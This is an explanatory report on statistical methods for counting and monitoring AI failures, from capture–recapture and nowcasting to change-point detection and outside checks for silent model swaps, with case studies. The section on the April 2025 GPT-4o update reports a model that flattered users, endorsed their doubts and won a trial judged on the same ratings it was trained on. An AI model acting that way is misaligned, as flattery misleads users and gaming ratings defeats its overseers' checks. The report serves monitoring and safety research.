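Capture–recapture avoids the need for a share at every step. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For incidents, being on a list takes the place of being caught. Suppose that list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both:

| | On list B | Not on list B |
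|---|---|---|
| **On list A** | 60 | 140 |
| **Not on list A** | 90 | unknown |

List A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40 percent. If being on B makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on A, then A should also contain 40 percent of all incidents. Its 200 incidents are 40 percent of 500. In general, where m is the number on both lists:

N = (n<sub>A</sub> × n<sub>B</sub>) / m = (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

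The two lists contain 290 different incidents. The estimated total is about 500, so about 210 are missing from both lists. The 95 percent confidence interval for the total is roughly 420 to 580, which accounts only for sampling error.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, every incident is equally easy to catch, the analyst matches records correctly, and both lists draw on the same closed set of events. The three known numbers in the table are compatible with any value in the empty cell, and the estimate of 210 depends on assuming independence. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes such assumptions as impossible to verify from the data.

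Unequal catchability can make the estimated total far too low. If 100 severe incidents have an 80 percent chance each of appearing on a given list, and 900 mild ones have a 10 percent chance, each list will have about 170 incidents and the two will share about 73. That gives an estimate of 396 instead of 1,000. This happens even if the lists' compilers never consult the same source, because severe incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

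Matching errors can instead inflate the estimate. If the analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents, it rises from 500 to 750. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous, so the analyst will often have to guess whether two records describe the same event. When merging databases, it is sensible to keep doubtful pairs separate, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate while a wrong one erases an incident. In capture–recapture, however, each missed merge also inflates the estimate of incidents absent from both lists.

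The lists must also cover the same kinds of event over the same period. The OECD's monitor, AIM, includes hazards that AIID would not accept. If 50 of list B's 150 records were such hazards, removing them would lower the estimate from 500 to 333.

#### Why the two best-known databases do not qualify

AIID and AIM both draw on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially. Suppose that 1,000 failures occur and the news covers 300 of them. Of those 300, AIID records 200 and AIM independently records 150, with 100 appearing in both. The formula then gives a total of 300, which is the number of failures that made the news and leaves out the 700 that did not.

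Shared sources therefore bias the estimate downward. If the matching is right and both databases use the same definition, the result is a minimum for the number of failures. It might still be useful as an estimate of how many *publicised* failures the databases miss.

No published study appears to have applied capture–recapture to AI incidents. Jiao and colleagues combined three databases into a set of 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from a similar collection called AIAAIC, and 47 from AIID. These counts exclude duplicates, so they can't be used for capture–recapture, which relies on knowing how many incidents appear in more than one database.

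Aviation researchers planned a similar estimate but abandoned it. They had meant to compare their merged dataset of air accidents, described in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), with two worldwide compilations. But they had already copied both compilations into the dataset, so any overlap would have been a product of their own software. They add that modelling the dependence would not fix this. A large AI dataset built by merging AIID and AIM would have the same problem if its coverage were then checked against AIID.

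### What more lists can repair

A third list helps if it draws on a source other than the news. In the example of 1,000 failures, a register of user complaints might capture 10 percent of them, whether or not they made the news. AIID and AIM together contain 250 different incidents, and 25 of the register's 100 are among them. Treating the two news databases as one list gives 250 × 100 / 25 = 1,000, the correct total. If the register's staff had also found their cases in newspapers, all three lists would have missed the 700 failures that never made the news.

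With three lists, a recorded incident can appear in any of seven combinations, and a statistical model can use the seven counts to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is linked. The model also needs an assumption about how those links extend to the eighth combination, the incidents on no list. That assumption cannot be tested from the counts. Adding more lists also will not reveal a type of failure that none of them could record.

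*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies a model of this kind to 1,562 recorded deadly incidents at sea. It sorts the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media. The model estimates that 2,170 to 2,952 incidents occurred in total. The records cover an estimated 53 to 72 percent of the incidents but 62 to 81 percent of the deaths, because large disasters are more likely to be reported.

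The UN migration agency's Missing Migrants Project compiled all four lists. If its staff had a UN report of a sinking, they might not have noted that a newspaper also covered it, so Zens and Sigman limit their claim to incidents missing from the project's own record. Researchers could sort AIID's reports by source in the same way, since the database had 4,743 reports for 962 incidents in March 2025. But the lists would be very unequal because nearly all the reports are from the media. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 percent of new incidents had a response from a company involved.

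#### Making one list random

An analyst can guarantee independence by choosing the second list at random. Ge and colleagues did this to count recurrences of breast cancer. They already had hospital reports of recurrence, some of them wrong. They drew 200 patients at random from a cancer registry and had specialists check their medical records. The random sample gives the rate of missed recurrences and a check on the accuracy of the hospital reports.

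An AI company could combine complaints with logs in the same way. Suppose users complain about 300 of a million sessions, and a check suggests that 80 percent of the complaints, or 240, concern real failures. Reviewers then read a random 20,000 sessions, or one in 50, and find 15 failures that nobody complained about, which represent about 750 across all sessions. The estimated total is about 990 failures, with a range of roughly 660 to 1,480, and the reporting probability for complaints is about 24 percent. An outsider with a list of news stories cannot do this, because there is no register of all AI use to sample from.

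### Company filings as a second list

Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) look like a promising second list, because companies must tell investors about material risks and can be liable for misleading statements. Two studies from 2026 matched AI incidents to these filings.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) found that companies identified only 4 of 307 AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and kept those they could link to a US-listed company that files domestic reports. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, including 238 at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

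| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

Reading every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows turned up no disclosures that the search had missed. With a sample of 40, the miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, or some 20 more incidents, so the true share is low but could be several times 1.3 percent. The incidents that companies disclosed in filings tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, the property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi unit, Cruise.

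*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) started from 9,001 incidents in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Company filings from before and after the incident were available for 1,901 of them, and the companies themselves reported 33 of those, or 1.7 percent. About half of the 1,901 belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed by its next filing, but that is a much looser test, which a sentence such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" can pass. The two studies share many AIID incidents, so the closeness of 1.3 and 1.7 percent is weaker confirmation than it appears.

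Both percentages measure how often companies told investors about incidents that were already public, so neither is a reporting probability that could correct an incident count. Dividing the 4 disclosed incidents by 1.3 percent returns the 307 incidents that the study started with.

Capture–recapture would require searching the filings for AI failures, whether or not AIID lists them. If such a search found 10 incidents at the same companies, including the 4 already known, the estimated total would be 307 × 10 / 4, or about 770. With an overlap of only 4, chance alone would allow a total anywhere from about 300 to 2,800. The estimate would probably also be too low, because expensive failures attract both journalists and lawyers.

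Filings also leave out most of the industry. No SEC-registered company was involved in 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI, which was outside their sample, to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Counting failures before the reports arrive

Some failures are missing from a database only because nobody has entered them yet. Nowcasting estimates how many, using the delays of earlier reports. The analyst arranges the records in a reporting triangle, with one row for each month in which failures occurred and one column for each month of delay. This invented example shows a database at the end of October:

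| Month of failure | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Recorded so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| August | 14 | 10 | 7 | | 31 | 34 |
| September | 12 | 9 | | | 21 | 30 |
| October | 12 | | | | 12 | 30 |

In older months with complete records, 40 percent of incident records arrived by the end of the first month, 70 percent by the end of the second and 90 percent by the end of the third. Dividing October's 12 records by 0.4 gives an estimated total of 30 incidents. Without this correction, the count seems to fall by more than half between August and October. The October estimate is rough, since a count of 12 is compatible with a final total of about 16 to 52. It also covers only failures that will eventually be recorded, so unreported failures need a separate correction.

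Real delays are much longer than in this example. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date each harm began with the date under which a database listed the incident. Where they knew both, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days later. Some of this delay is an artefact, because they used 1 January when they knew only the year in which a harm began. But recent failures with long delays are not in the data yet, which makes delays look shorter than they are. If the figures are roughly right, late 2026 is too early for a complete count of the failures of mid-2025.

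AIM's counts settle sooner because it limits article collection to four days, but correcting for those four days does not account for the months a failure may take to become news.

#### When editors work through a backlog

Nowcasting assumes that future reports will arrive in the same pattern as past ones, but there is little reason to expect this of a volunteer-supported archive. AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, a 36 percent rise. Many of the added incidents were older events, including the Kosovo cluster, which one editor found by searching past coverage.

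A search of that kind can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose that editors go back through old newspapers and find 30 more incidents for each earlier month, doubling each month's total to 60. The share of incidents entered in the first month falls from 40 to 20 percent, so the estimate for October doubles from 30 to 60. That estimate is right only if the editors later search October's newspapers just as thoroughly. But if the search keeps them so busy that they enter only 6 of October's incidents instead of 12, the usual 40 percent gives an estimate of 15, and failures seem to have halved.

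An analyst can avoid the first error by leaving out records that came from special searches, if the database labels them. Avoiding the second requires a measure of the editors' workload, such as the number of submissions waiting for review.

### Bounds when nobody knows the reporting probability

For many kinds of failure, none of these corrections is possible, but the analyst can still work out which failure rates are inconsistent with the data. The economist Charles Manski developed methods for this, called partial identification, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying them to incident databases.

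Suppose a database has 50 genuine, distinct records of some failure. At least 50 such failures occurred, and without further assumptions the only upper limit is the total amount of use. If experts agree that between 0.1 and 5 percent of these failures get recorded, the number of failures must be between 1,000 and 50,000. Even that wide range could be enough to show that a planned reporting office needs more than two staff.

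Bounds on a trend are often tighter, because only the change in reporting matters:

change in failure rate = change in reports per unit of use ÷ change in reporting probability

In the self-driving example from Mengesha and colleagues, recorded incidents per mile fell by 43 percent between 2024 and 2025. If the reporting probability changed by no more than 20 percent in either direction, the true rate fell by between 28 and 52 percent. If the new federal rules cut the reporting probability by 43 percent, the true rate did not fall. An analyst who cannot measure the reporting probability can still publish this break-even figure and let readers judge whether a drop in reporting that large is plausible.

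#### Is the bias stable?

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to levels, but this depends on reporting bias being stable, and evidence from public health suggests that it often isn't. When laboratories changed their priorities in May 2009, the influenza multiplier rose from 33 to 84, so the same number of reports represented 2.5 times as many illnesses.

A larger change affected the count of a group of dangerous *E. coli* strains other than O157. The 2011 *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* used 1,579 confirmed infections a year and a multiplier of 106.8 to account for undiagnosed cases. Scallan Walter and colleagues used 15,648 confirmed infections and a multiplier of 42.7. Confirmed infections rose tenfold, but estimated illnesses caught from food in the United States rose only 2.4-fold. The differences come partly from laboratories adopting tests that find the bacteria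 without growing them, and partly from changes in estimation methods.

Sources for AI failures are probably less stable than these. In company filings, the share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies were mostly responding to general interest in AI after ChatGPT appeared. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 6 percent of first disclosures of a risk followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. According to the OECD's AIM page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention, which could change the chance that a given failure gets news coverage.

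A change of less than about 2.5-fold in reported AI failures per unit of use is weak evidence on its own, because reporting has shifted that much in better-funded surveillance systems. Better reporting has less room to raise counts of severe failures, because a larger share of them is already reported. In 2009, about 37 percent of hospital patients were reported, so better reporting could have raised their count at most 2.7-fold. Only about 1.2 percent of other patients were reported after mid-May, so their count could have risen as much as 84-fold. A rising count of deaths is therefore stronger evidence of a real increase than a rising count of minor errors, although a falling count of either may only mean that people have stopped reporting.

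## Detecting a change in the failure rate

A provider also needs to know when a failure rate changed, preferably within days. Prospective detection means checking each new count as it arrives and raising an alarm soon after a change. Retrospective segmentation means dividing a finished series at the points where its level shifted. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* uses both on seven and a half years of Ethiopian data. It identifies past surges from the full series, then tests whether alarm methods that used only the data up to a given week would have found them.

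### False alarms and delay

Suppose an AI system normally averages 4 recorded failures a day, and its operator investigates any day with 12 or more. If failures are independent, an ordinary day has a 0.09 percent chance of reaching 12 (the false alarm rate), and the average time until a false alarm (the average run length) is about 1,090 days. If the rate doubles to 8 a day, each day has an 11 percent chance of reaching 12, so the detection delay averages about nine days. Lowering the threshold below 12 would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms.

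The operator can do better by adding up evidence from several days. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The operator chooses a baseline of 4 and a rate worth catching, here 8, and calculates a reference value between them:

k = (8 − 4) / ln(8 / 4) = 5.77

Each day the operator adds the new count x to the running sum S, subtracts k, and resets the sum to zero if it has gone negative:

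S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − k)

| Day | Failures | Failures minus 5.77 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.23 | 5.46 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.23 | 9.69 |

With a threshold of 8, the alarm comes on day 4, although no single day reached 12. This CUSUM has an average run length of roughly 1,400 days and detects a doubling in about four and a half days on average, so it does better than the daily limit on both measures. Lowering the threshold to 5 would cut the delay to about three days but would cause a false alarm about every six months.

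The method works best for the size of change it was designed to detect. A rise from 4 to 5 failures a day would take two or three months to trigger an alarm, because 5 is still below the reference value and the sum keeps falling back to zero. An operator who wants to detect small rises sooner has to choose a lower target and accept slower detection of large ones.

#### When use changes

The reference value has to grow with use. If 4 and 8 are rates per million sessions, the operator subtracts 5.77 for every million sessions that day. The same four counts then look quite different in a product that is gaining users:

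| Day | Sessions (millions) | Failures | Amount subtracted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 5.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 8.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 8.66 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 10 | 10.39 | 0 |

The absence of an alarm is correct, because failures grew only about as fast as sessions. Changes in the reporting probability are harder to adjust for, and a CUSUM cannot distinguish them from changes in the failure rate.

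### Using past years as the baseline

A fixed baseline of 4 a day suits a stable process, but many diseases have seasons and long-term trends. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review, describes the method that Farrington and colleagues introduced in 1996 for reports reaching a British surveillance centre. The UK Health Security Agency now uses a revised version, which *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* sets out. Software fits a regression to the past five years of weekly counts:

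log(expected count) = constant + trend × week + seasonal term

The seasonal term takes one of ten levels, depending on the time of year. Past weeks that were themselves far above expectation get less weight, since an old outbreak would otherwise raise the baseline and hide a new one. The software then calculates an upper limit that an ordinary week has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding, and an exceedance score:

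score = (observed − expected) / (limit − expected)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. If the model expects 40 cases and the limit is 62, then 58 cases score 0.82 and 70 cases score 1.36.

The limit of 62 allows for clustering. Disease counts usually vary more than independent events would, and in this example the variance is 1.5 times the mean. If cases were independent, the limit would be about 57, and a week with 58 cases would have set off an alarm. AI failures cluster too, so a plain Poisson CUSUM will probably produce more false alarms than its calculated run length implies.

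Few AI systems have the history this method needs. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so even its records don't cover five years, and it has changed models many times since. A seasonal pattern estimated from one model's users may not fit the next model's. The method can also miss rare failures. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, the Farrington software sets the score to zero for some very sparse series, so they can't trigger an alarm.

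The malaria researchers also tested CDC's EARS methods, which use a shorter baseline of seven periods by default. An AI provider could use the past few weeks as its baseline, but if the failure rate rose slowly, the increase would enter the baseline and raise the limit too.

### Finding breaks in a finished series

Once a series is complete, an analyst can use the data on both sides of a possible break. PELT (pruned exact linear time) looks for the set of change points that minimizes the total fitting error across segments plus a fixed penalty for each change point. Without the penalty, the best fit would put a break after almost every day. PELT stays fast on long series by pruning candidate dates that cannot be part of the best solution.

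Suppose a system has 40 failures in ten days and 80 in the next ten. Splitting the series in the middle improves the fit by 13.6, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood. If the penalty is 6, PELT keeps the break. With only three days on each side, at the same rates of 4 and 8 a day, the improvement would be 4.1 and PELT would report no change. Because the choice of penalty can change the number of breaks, a published change point should include the penalty used.

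A hidden Markov model instead assumes that the system moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own failure rate. Suppose there are two states, averaging 4 and 8 failures a day, and the system has a 5 percent chance of switching each day. If the system was certainly in the low state yesterday and has 7 failures on each of the next three days, the probability that it is in the high state rises to 11, 29 and then 51 percent. Analysts working retrospectively also use later counts to revise the probabilities for earlier days.

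Abraham and colleagues used both PELT and a hidden Markov model on incident databases, choosing between them according to the pattern they expected. PELT gives specific dates, which suits a lasting shift, while a hidden Markov model gives probabilities, which suits a risk that rises and falls.

### Checking every day

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If an analyst tests at the 5 percent level each time new data arrive and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent after ten looks and 37 percent after a hundred.

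Always-valid (or anytime-valid) tests avoid this. In the simplest version, the analyst keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable all the data so far are under a rate of 8 than under a rate of 4. If the true rate is 4, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks. For daily counts of 5, 9, 8 and 10, the ratio is 0.6, 5.5, 26 and 483, so the analyst could stop on day 3.

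The always-valid test looks faster than the CUSUM here only because the change happened at the start. If the failure rate doubled after thirty ordinary days, the ratio would already be far below 1 and would take about 26 days to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. An always-valid test is therefore better for comparing two versions from a known release date, and a CUSUM is better for open-ended monitoring.

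#### Thousands of series at once

A provider with 20 model versions, 50 large customers and 10 types of failure could monitor 10,000 separate series. At Farrington's usual false alarm rate of 0.5 percent a week, about 50 series would raise a false alarm each week. If 20 series had really changed and the method detected 16 of them, only 24 percent of the alarms would be genuine. Most alarms would be false because so few series had changed, just as most flags from a classifier are wrong when failures are rare.

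Requiring a much smaller p-value for each alarm would reduce false alarms, but keeping the chance of even one below 5 percent would require a limit of 5 in a million, and many real changes would be missed. A less strict rule, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst sorts the 10,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.00001. Flagging everything up to that point keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below 10 percent, if the series are independent. Health agencies often use a simpler method. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* describes how the software ranks flagged diseases by exceedance score so that staff can start at the top.

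A provider needs to monitor both pooled and single-customer series. If each of 100 customers has 0.04 failures a day, a doubling is almost impossible to see in any one customer's data, but it raises the pooled count from 4 a day to 8, and the CUSUM detects it within a week. In the pooled series, however, normal variation among the other customers hides a fault that affects only one.

### Releases are known change points

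Providers usually know when they changed a model, so they don't have to search for the date. They can give the new version to a random share of users and compare the two versions' failure rates over the same days. A news story, a school holiday or a new complaint button affects both groups, so this method avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after comparison.

This approach works less well when failures are rare. Suppose the old version has 400 failures a day across all users, and 5 percent of users get a new version that fails twice as often. That group would have about 40 failures on the first day instead of 20, which is easy to detect. If the old version has only 4 failures a day, the group would have about 12 in a month instead of 6, and it would have 12 or more by chance about one time in 50 even if the failure rate had not changed. Moving half of all users to the new version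 would make the increase clear in about two weeks, but it would give half of them the worse version.

Staged comparison doesn't help people who don't know that anything changed. Business customers, researchers and regulators mostly reach models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. The provider can replace the model, compress it to save money, or change the hardware without changing the model's name.

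### Detecting silent changes from outside

Watching for failures is a slow way to detect a change in the failure rate, because failures are rare. Several recent methods instead look for any change in the model's output.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 API endpoints, each being one model as served by one provider. Each request asked for one output token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary even when the model has not changed, because a request's result depends slightly on the hardware and on the other requests processed with it, so the study compared averages over adjacent windows of 24 requests.

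One study reported a change only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is extremely strict, but the study collected over 1.7 million responses, and testing every hour at the 0.5 percent level would have produced thousands of false alarms. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users could reasonably expect the published weights to stay the same. It found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

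None of the 37 detections has been confirmed, so the method's false alarm rate in real use is unknown. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

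A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest randomness setting, a model answers most prompts the same way every time, and a small change in its weights makes no visible difference. On a tied prompt, it sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The researchers find these prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers.

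Three replies to a single tied prompt are too few to show a change, because an unchanged model that picks each of two tokens half the time will give the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. The study combined five prompts, and its field trial also required the shift to last at least four days, which reduces false alarms but delays detection by four days.

That trial covered 53 endpoints over 23 days and found 8 changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter one. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. However, a count of 8 is compatible with any rate from 1.0 to 4.7 per endpoint per year, and the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so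 the higher rate is not evidence that silent changes became more common.

#### Checking whether the model is the one advertised

Related methods test whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to sell. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper model often answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the seller money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. With so few checks, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent.

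Substitution is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. A changed setting shifts all the responses somewhat, whereas sending a few requests to a cheaper model produces a few responses that look very unlikely to have come from the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish substitution from honest differences in settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) discusses the risk that a dishonest provider will recognise an auditor's test questions and send those to the genuine model.

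None of these methods measures failures, so a detected change could be an improvement or have no effect that users would notice. Detection is useful for surveillance because it gives outsiders the date of the change, which they would otherwise lack.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

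| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users look good, but some expert testers say the model feels slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | All users have the update |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full return to the previous version begins, and takes about 24 hours |

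Three days from first release to first fix is quick. The more serious failure came before release, when OpenAI's staged comparison, of the kind described above, favored the more sycophantic model. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model can score better on all three. A CUSUM of thumbs-down ratings might well have stayed at zero while the failure spread.

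The update had also added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The only contrary evidence was the testers' impression, and managers gave the numbers more weight. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block releases over behaviour problems even when the trial results look good.

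### The Claude bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic took much longer to find faults that made Claude's answers worse in late summer 2025. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces them to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. The dates below come from the postmortem and the company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 start going to servers set up for much longer inputs |
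| 25–26 August | Two more bugs appear. One inserts stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discards the likeliest next word |
| 29 August | A routine change in how traffic is distributed sends many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests are affected |
| 2–4 September | First fixes |
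| 9 September | The status log describes two bugs as resolved |
| 12 September | Anthropic finds that one of them also affected Claude Opus 3 |

The routing bug therefore lasted 30 days. Users complained during August, but the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which produced what the company called "a confusing mix of reports" (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because the company had no clear way to match public complaints to recent changes in its systems.

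The overall average was of little use in early August because too few requests were misrouted to change it much. Suppose 5 percent of normal responses and 20 percent of misrouted ones are poor. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall share of poor responses rises from 5 to 5.12 percent. To detect that rise reliably, reviewers would have to grade more than half a million responses from before the change and as many from after it. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take about 75 responses from each. The provider knows which server handled each request, so this comparison takes almost no extra work once someone thinks to make it.

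Outside monitoring would have had the same trouble. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, one test request an hour for a day has an 18 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Misrouting was concentrated in particular conversations, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

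#### A similar episode in 2026

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its live systems. In the spring of 2026 users again noticed a decline before the company could explain it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to its coding products:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long Claude reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
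| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The company began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. It had deliberately lowered the reasoning setting as a trade-off and announced the change, so the date was known from the start, but it took a month to judge that users were worse off. For the deletion bug, two unrelated internal experiments hid the symptoms from staff. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of testing, and the company found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

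None of the three changes affected the API, so every outside method described above would have correctly found no change there. Anthropic has said that it will have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, and that it will give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial period and then release them gradually.

### How often monitoring misses a failure

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how common such misses are. Of 36 production failures documented in court records, regulatory filings, company postmortems and the press, 19 (53 percent) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

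| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |

The pattern across failure types is plausible because servers that crash or slow down trigger standard alarms, whereas a fluent answer with an invented legal citation looks like normal operation. Claude's bugs are a counterexample, since they arose in the infrastructure but still went undetected for weeks.

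The 53 percent figure for silent failures is much less reliable. With 36 incidents, chance alone allows anything from about 36 to 70 percent. The evaluation failures are silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45 percent. Bajaj was the only person to label the incidents, and a second expert checked only the type of failure, for 20 of them. The sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was ordinary software from 1999. Selection probably matters most. It raises the silent share because a failure that sets off an alarm and is fixed within the hour seldom reaches a court or a newspaper, but it also lowers the share because failures that nobody ever noticed cannot be in the dataset.

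## Incident databases tested on self-driving cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to check how well records based on news reports reveal changes in a failure rate. Companies that test such cars in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, so the researchers could compare the AI Incident Database (AIID) with those reports. They then applied their methods to deepfakes, for which no mandatory record exists.

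### How the framework assigns a phase

The framework puts each month of a series into one of six phases. Analysts first raise the most recent counts to allow for late reports, by up to fivefold for the latest month in the deepfake series. They adjust for exposure where they can and, for deepfakes, also for media attention, measured by Google searches for the word. They then apply PELT and, for cars, a hidden Markov model.

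The risk score and the trend determine the phase. The risk score is how many standard deviations a month's value is from the series' average, and the trend is the slope over three months.

| Phase | Risk score | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents recorded | Any |
| Rare occurrence | Low | Rising |
| Rapid expansion | Any | Rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | High | Flat or falling |
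| Endemic, mitigated | Middle | Flat or falling |
| Rare and mitigated | Low | Flat or falling |

For cars, a low score is below −0.3 and a high one is 0.3 or more. A low and rising score fits two phases, so the rules are not quite complete. "Mitigated" is misleading because it means only that the score is lower, whether or not anyone addressed the problem. A failure that had always been common would score close to zero, which represents its own average, and would count as mitigated.

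### Agreement with California's record

AIID recorded 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57 percent of months. In the period both sources cover, AIID recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means no linear relationship. Because newspapers may report collisions late, the correlation was also calculated with the AIID series shifted by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

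The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months. If each had assigned its usual mix of phases at random, they would have agreed in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a simpler version of the weighted kappa that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used, gives no credit for near misses:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0.062 is about 6 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

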